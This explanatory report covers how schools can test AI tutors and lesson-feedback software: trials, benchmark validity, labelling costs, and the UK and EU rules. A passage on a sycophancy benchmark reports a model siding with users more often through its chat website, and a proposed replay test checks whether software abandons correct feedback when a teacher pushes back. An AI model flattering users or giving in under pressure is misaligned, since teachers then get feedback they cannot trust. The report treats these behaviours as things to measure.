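How much students use a tutor depends partly on its design. Khan Academy first offered Khanmigo as an icon to click, then made it open by default in January 2026, during the trial's second year. Liu thinks students liked Goblins because they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. The choice of model can also affect use. In *StudentBench*'s math sessions, faster replies correlated with more messages, and more messages correlated with more correct practice and larger gains. These are only correlations, but a model that scores a few points higher on exams by reasoning for longer could lose some students' attention while they wait.

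The prompt may explain part of LearnLM's result. Eedi's working hypothesis in *AI in education 7* is that LearnLM did well because its instructions were to get students to reflect on their own reasoning, while experienced tutors tended to find the misconception and fix it quickly. If so, human tutors with the same instructions might have done as well.

The same product can also have different effects depending on the teacher. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a ten-week trial by Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in Turkey. Some teachers received a ChatGPT-based assistant, which they used mostly to produce notes, assignments and exams. Their students became less motivated, though average achievement didn't change. Achievement fell only among students whose teachers had been getting weaker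 results before the trial. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise the AI's drafts while weaker ones use them as they are, but the researchers didn't observe the lessons. In another trial, which Oreopoulos and Low cite, an AI system gave human tutors suggestions during sessions, and the least experienced tutors' students gained most. A school with many new teachers therefore can't use a model's score to predict which of these results it would get.

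The choice of measure can change the conclusion even within one trial. On Eedi, human tutors beat written hints by 26 points when students retried the same question, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which 275 students worked with ChatGPT, a tutor called Iris, or no AI. Both AI groups did better than the control group on the exercise, but on a supervised test without help, they gained 0.01 and 0.07 standard deviations less.

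### Are the trials out of date?

Companies can fairly reply that trials take so long that the products tested are no longer sold. Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* warns that a tool may look different by the time researchers publish their results. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is several generations old. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini, and Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo after the Tennessee trial ended. When critics quoted Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, on Khanmigo's limited early impact, he replied in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he had been talking about the first version.

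Some of these findings will become outdated sooner than others. Newer models make fewer mathematical mistakes, so students who copy from them will copy fewer wrong answers. But copying, and the reluctance to ask for help that Oreopoulos and Low observed, depend as much on students and product design as on the model. A tutor that starts the conversation or remembers a student's earlier work might overcome that reluctance, but this would need testing.

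Trials can also be quicker than the usual academic timetable. *StudentBench* took two months and added new models as they became available. It was this quick because it gave adults only one hour of exam preparation, so it can't replace a year-long trial in a school. Companies can use even faster measures. Khan Academy checks within minutes whether students answer the next problem on the same skill correctly without Khanmigo's help. But in a smaller experiment in the Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that AI help improved accuracy on the next question, while the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. The quick measure is therefore useful for rejecting changes that don't help at all, but it is weak evidence that a change will produce lasting learning.

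The objection applies less to a trial designed to validate a benchmark. Such a trial tests whether students learn more from models with higher scores, and that relationship could still hold after the models in the study are no longer available. Researchers would need to recheck it occasionally, especially once most new models score near the top of the benchmark, but not for every release. A school could then use the benchmark to judge a model released last week.

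## How should a model be tested before it is used in teaching?

Until researchers validate a benchmark against measured learning, schools have to gather their own evidence that a model suits their purpose. Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, developed the argument-based approach to validity, a method for deciding what evidence to collect. Kane holds that validity applies to the claims people use test scores to support, not to the test itself, so each claim needs its own evidence. Schroeder and colleagues apply the same idea to AI benchmarks, and treat their science scores as evidence of a model's performance, not of an underlying competence.

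Kane's method is to state exactly how someone intends to use the score, list the inferences that lead from the score to that use, and then look for evidence on the weakest inference. For example, passing a driving theory test supports the claim that someone knows the rules of the road. Concluding that they can drive safely requires a further inference, which a longer theory test would not support.

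The weakest inference behind a claim matters most. Suppose a claim depends on five independent inferences, and a buyer is 90 percent confident in four of them and 30 percent confident in the fifth. The buyer should be only about 20 percent confident in the whole claim. Becoming certain of one of the four would raise that to 22 percent, while raising confidence in the fifth from 30 to 60 percent would bring it to 39 percent.

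### One district's decision

A hypothetical school district wants its 60 middle-school mathematics teachers to ask students for their reasoning more often. A supplier offers software that transcribes a recorded lesson, plays back the moments when the teacher asked for reasoning, and suggests questions she could have asked at other points. Only the teacher sees the results. The supplier points out that the software's model ranks near the top of the Pedagogy Benchmark.

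The district hopes that teachers who use the software will question students better, and that the students will learn more mathematics. Predicting that outcome from the exam score takes at least five inferences.

| Inference | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The score reflects knowledge of teaching | It may partly reflect general skill at exams |
| A model with this knowledge recognises presses for reasoning in the district's lessons | The best model in the 2025 transcript study raised about three false alarms for every real press it found |
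| Its suggested questions suit the class | In tutoring replays, models rarely pushed for rigor appropriately without detailed instructions |
| Teachers use the feedback and change their questioning | They may ignore it or believe its mistakes |
| Students learn more as a result | Even trained observers' ratings of lessons barely tracked learning |

Hardy and Kim call chains like this cascading proxies, in which easier measures stand in for the outcome people want. The last inference is probably the weakest, but testing it takes a year. The district should therefore run the quicker tests first, because if the model fails any of them, the year-long test is unnecessary.

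### Screening with an exam

The CDPK's 899 questions come to roughly a million tokens, so a run costs about ten cents with the cheapest models and a few dollars with most others. For science lessons, Schroeder and colleagues offer free tests of 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school questions, with separate scores for each area of the American science standards. Several of the smaller models they tested did well, and a district could run one on its own computers so recordings of children never leave its control. A language model wrote the science questions, though, and a former science teacher found that some did not match the standards.

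An exam can rule out a model that lacks basic knowledge of teaching or the subject. The district might drop any model that scores clearly below 70 percent and ignore differences above that. The threshold is a judgement, and it should be low because a system trained on expert labels can recognise talk moves fairly well even when it uses a modest model.

### Testing the product

Researchers usually test a model through its API, a connection that lets one program send prompts to another, but teachers use a finished product with its own instructions, settings and filters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference can matter. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the ordinary chat website, and repeated each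 question five times.

Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites than through the APIs, and the answers varied more between runs. The models also ranked differently, with the rank correlation between API and website averaging 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. The correlation was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent, but only 0.11 on one where they ranged from about 92 to 96 percent.

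The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test presents two versions of a personal dispute, with the fault reversed in the second, and measures how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse on the website than through the API. A similar gap in the district's software would matter because teachers learn little from feedback that always flatters them.

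Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions to the API requests hardly changed the gap in accuracy. The companies don't reveal exactly which model a website runs, so some of the gap may come from differences between models. A supplier's product built on the API might show a smaller gap or none. The district can avoid the problem by testing the software exactly as teachers will use it, starting from the classroom recording and using the supplier's real prompt.

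### Labelling the district's own lessons

The district could test the software on recordings of its own lessons, because public transcripts can't show how well it handles the district's accents, microphones and curriculum. Two experienced teachers could label every teacher utterance in 30 lessons recorded across its schools, without seeing the software's output, and then settle their disagreements.

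Zhang and colleagues paid the teachers who annotated their tutoring transcripts $35 an hour, rising to $40 after five hours and $45 after 15. At those rates, if a lesson takes two hours to label, the district's two labellers would each work 60 hours and earn $2,600, or $5,200 in total. Transcription and parental consent would add to the cost.

A typical lesson has three or four presses for reasoning, so thirty lessons should contain about 100. If the software finds 80 of them, its recall is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. With only ten lessons, the margin would be about 13 points.

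The district should decide how many errors it will accept before it sees the results, and base the limits on the harm each error does. A wrong clip tells a teacher that she asked for reasoning when she didn't, which undermines the purpose of the software. A missed press only costs her a moment of encouragement. Playing clips does more good than harm on balance if

precision > harm of a wrong clip / (harm of a wrong clip + benefit of a right clip)

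If a wrong clip does twice as much harm as a right one does good, precision must exceed two thirds for the clips to do more good than harm. The district might therefore require 70 percent precision but accept 50 percent recall. If principals also used the counts to appraise teachers, a wrong clip might do nine times as much harm as a right one did good, and precision would have to exceed 90 percent. The best model in the 2025 transcript study had 24 percent precision, which is too low for either use.

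The district also needs to compare the results with what teachers have now. If a coach currently visits each teacher once a term, the coach could sit in on some of the recorded lessons and list the presses for reasoning. Software that makes more mistakes than the coach could still be worth having if it is available every week. The district could also compare the software with a free search for phrases such as "why" and "how do you know", and should stop if the software does no better. Hardy and Kim made a similarly simple comparison when they checked how well a teacher's years of experience tracked student learning, which gives a realistic standard for judging the models' ratings.

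The district should report precision and recall separately for each talk move, with uncertainty intervals. A product that is correct on 95 percent of restatements and 45 percent of presses for reasoning has the same average as one that is correct on 70 percent of each, but only the second meets the district's limit.

The supplier shouldn't see these 30 lessons, because it could tune the software to them, even unintentionally. If it needs examples from the district, it can have a separate set. The district also needs a written agreement that nobody will train models on the test lessons.

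### Trying out the suggested questions

Labels can't show whether the software's suggested questions would work, but the district could test them with replays, as in TutorMoments. The district would stop a lesson transcript where the teacher could have asked students to explain their reasoning, have the software suggest a question, and let simulated students respond. One student should answer willingly, another should say "I don't know", and a third should demand the answer, because Neagu and colleagues found that real students often bypass a tutor's questions. The software would then have to suggest what the teacher might do next.

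Someone should also play a teacher who rejects correct feedback, for instance by insisting that "Did everyone get that?" asked students for their reasoning. Software that withdraws its feedback in response would reinforce the habit the district wants to change.

If an average of 3.5 teachers reviewed each of 100 moments, as in TutorMoments, at six minutes per review, the work would take 35 hours and cost about $1,300. Experienced teachers often disagree about how to respond to a moment, so the district should count a suggestion as a failure only if most of the teachers reviewing it reject it. The district might stop if more than a fifth of the suggestions fail, or if the software regularly withdraws correct feedback under pressure.

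Testing with simulated students can rule out software that gives answers away or suggests the same question whatever the students say. It can't show that real students would learn more, because simulated students tend to understand too easily.

If a language model does the judging, the district should check a sample of its judgements against the teachers', and check again whenever the judge changes. Zhang and colleagues were developing their scoring with Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic released Opus 4.8. They tested both before switching and found that the two agreed with teachers about equally well.

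### Teachers with and without the software

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) offers a way to test what people achieve with a model. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge. Each question was answered by a model alone, by people alone, and by people who could chat with the model. The models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some participants had to try a question themselves before opening the chat, while others could open it straight away.

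When the models worked alone and could answer in their own words, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama on average. When people used them, the gap shrank to nine points for those who went straight to the chat and five for those who had tried the question first. Because GPT-4o's lead was so much smaller in use than on the benchmark, a school might reasonably choose the weaker model if it were cheaper or could run on the school's own computers.

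The benchmark's format also mattered. A model's accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 points when the model had to reply with a single letter, as on the CDPK, and by 10 points when it could answer freely.

The conversations help explain this. People entered the question more or less as written, got an answer and submitted it in only 34 percent of them. They often asked a related question or left out information the model needed. Chang and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but the person using it got the question wrong. The model had given the right answer in only 36 percent of these conversations, and no clear answer in 43 percent. The chats still helped more often than they hurt. Among people who tried a question first, 54 percent of wrong answers became right after the chat, and 10 percent of right answers became wrong.

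Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were online workers answering questions they hadn't chosen, and the study measured their answers while they could use AI, not what they learned. It included only two models, too few to show whether a ranking of more models would stay the same.

Chang and colleagues also trained a simulated user on the conversations. On new questions, its results correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. Llama's own accuracy correlated almost as strongly, at 0.61, so the simulation is not yet a good substitute for people.

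The district could adapt the design by asking 30 of its teachers to review transcripts of lessons it has already labelled, half with the software and half without. They would mark where the teacher pressed students to explain their reasoning and write a question they might have asked. The district already knows how accurate the software is alone, so it could see whether teachers catch its mistakes or accept them. At two hours each and $35 an hour, this would cost $2,100. Chang and colleagues paid the 650 people in their main study $5 each plus ten cents per correct answer, or roughly $4,000 at most. The district should stop if teachers do no better with the software than without it, or if they accept most of the clips it gets wrong.

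### A trial that measures learning

If the software passes these tests, the district could randomly choose half of the 60 teachers to use it for a year and give it to the others the year after. Earlier trials found that gains made with AI can vanish once it is taken away, so the district should record lessons a few weeks after switching the software off. People who don't know which teachers used it would count how often each teacher pressed students to explain their reasoning. Both groups' students would take the usual end-of-year test without AI.

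The test costs nothing extra because students take it anyway. Labelling two lessons from each teacher, at two hours a lesson, would take 240 hours and cost about $10,000.

A trial of this size can show whether teachers' questioning changed, but it will probably miss small effects on learning. Suppose each teacher has 25 students in the trial, 15 percent of the variation in test scores lies between classes, and earlier scores explain 60 percent of the variation both between and within classes. With 60 teachers, the trial would detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five. Detecting an effect of 0.1 as reliably would take about 230 teachers. The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08, and several districts would have to run the trial together to measure effects that small.

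During the year, the district should track complaints, how many teachers still use the software, and how many clips they mark as wrong. It should end the trial early if these errors exceed its limit. At the end, it should drop the software if questioning hasn't changed, or if students' scores have fallen by more than the amount it set in advance. If questioning improves but test scores show no clear change, the district can conclude that the software affects teaching, but not that it raises achievement.

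### Testing again after an update

The supplier may replace the underlying model during the year, so the district's contract should require notice of any change. Even a small version change can matter. On the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, accessed through the API, differed by an average of 4.5 points. Rerunning the labelled lessons and replays costs little because the district has already paid for the labels, though teachers would need to review some of the new suggestions. The district would have to repeat the teacher study or the trial only if these tests showed a clear difference.

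The district should also add a few newly labelled lessons to the test each year, because a supplier that learns its results can gradually overfit the software to the old lessons.

### Official requirements in 2026

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets safety standards for products supplied to schools and colleges. Suppliers should state what a product is for, provide sufficient evidence that it does this, and support any claims about its impact with "robust and transparent evidence". They should test it with a diverse and realistic range of users, and test new versions for safety before releasing them. The standards don't mention benchmark scores or specify how many test users or what error rate would be sufficient. A supplier could include a benchmark result in its evidence, but an exam score alone would not show that feedback software works with realistic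 users.

Some of the standards would apply directly to the district's software if the district were in England. Under them, products for both teachers and students should avoid flattery and unjustified confidence. The test with a teacher who rejects correct feedback would help to check this. The Department for Education also expects products for students to give hints before answers, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt, except in specific cases such as reviewing prior knowledge. This rule could cause the same problem as tutoring benchmarks that penalise giving answers.

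The European Union's AI Act sets stricter legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's list of these systems, which includes those intended to evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used only to guide a student's learning. An AI tutor that assesses students and chooses their next task could therefore count as high-risk. The list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so the district's software would probably be high-risk in the EU if principals used its counts in appraisals.

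If only the teacher sees the results, the supplier could claim an exemption for systems that don't materially influence decisions, but it would have to document its reasons and register the system. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, and a running record of one teacher's habits might count as profiling. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give practical examples to help with such decisions.

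Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* states that suppliers must test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance to suit the intended purpose. Article 15, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires suppliers to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A benchmark score could therefore count as evidence if it measured how well the product serves its intended purpose. The precision of the district's clips would meet that condition much better than a rank on a teachers' exam.

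These duties will apply to high-risk education systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, last updated October 2026). The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help suppliers comply were late. By October, only one had appeared, on quality management, so suppliers still have no official standard for how accurate a classroom product must be. Schools can also consult the Commission's revised guidelines on AI and data in teaching, which are non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

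### Who can afford this?

The district's tests before the trial would cost about $8,600, and the trial would add about $10,000, not counting staff time. A large district might find that reasonable, but a single school or a two-person company probably couldn't afford it. If only big suppliers could afford the evidence, strict requirements might drive out good products from small companies. The European Union recognises part of this problem in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules. The regulation describes the burden of compliance as heavier than expected and calls for targeted support for smaller companies.

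Shared resources can reduce the cost of testing. Zhang and colleagues have released 462 tutoring transcripts, the teachers' annotations and their code. Hardy and Kim's materials include links to the NCTE lesson transcripts, the observers' ratings and the full output of their models. Chang and colleagues have released their conversations, and Wang and colleagues offer a free tool for testing chat websites, although some websites' terms may forbid automated queries. According to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the Department for Education is also working with the university on an online set of imagined examples to explain the department's standards. These could help a small developer understand the standards but wouldn't replace test data.

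Public data suit early development better than a final decision, because they come from other schools and future models may train on them. Districts could instead pool their own labelled lessons. A university or public agency could keep these lessons private and test every supplier's product on them. If ten districts shared the $5,200 cost of labelling, each would pay $520. The pooled set would represent any one district less closely than that district's own lessons would, so each district should still check how a product performs on a few of its own.

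A school with no budget can still reject a bad product. A teacher could run a few recorded lessons through the software and check the first 20 clips it labels as presses for reasoning, which might take an hour. If only five are right, the 95 percent interval for precision runs from about 11 to 47 percent, well below the 70 percent limit. Approving a product takes much more evidence, because even if 16 of the 20 were right, the true precision could quite possibly be below 70 percent. The school can ask the supplier for that evidence, and the standards in England make suppliers responsible for providing it.
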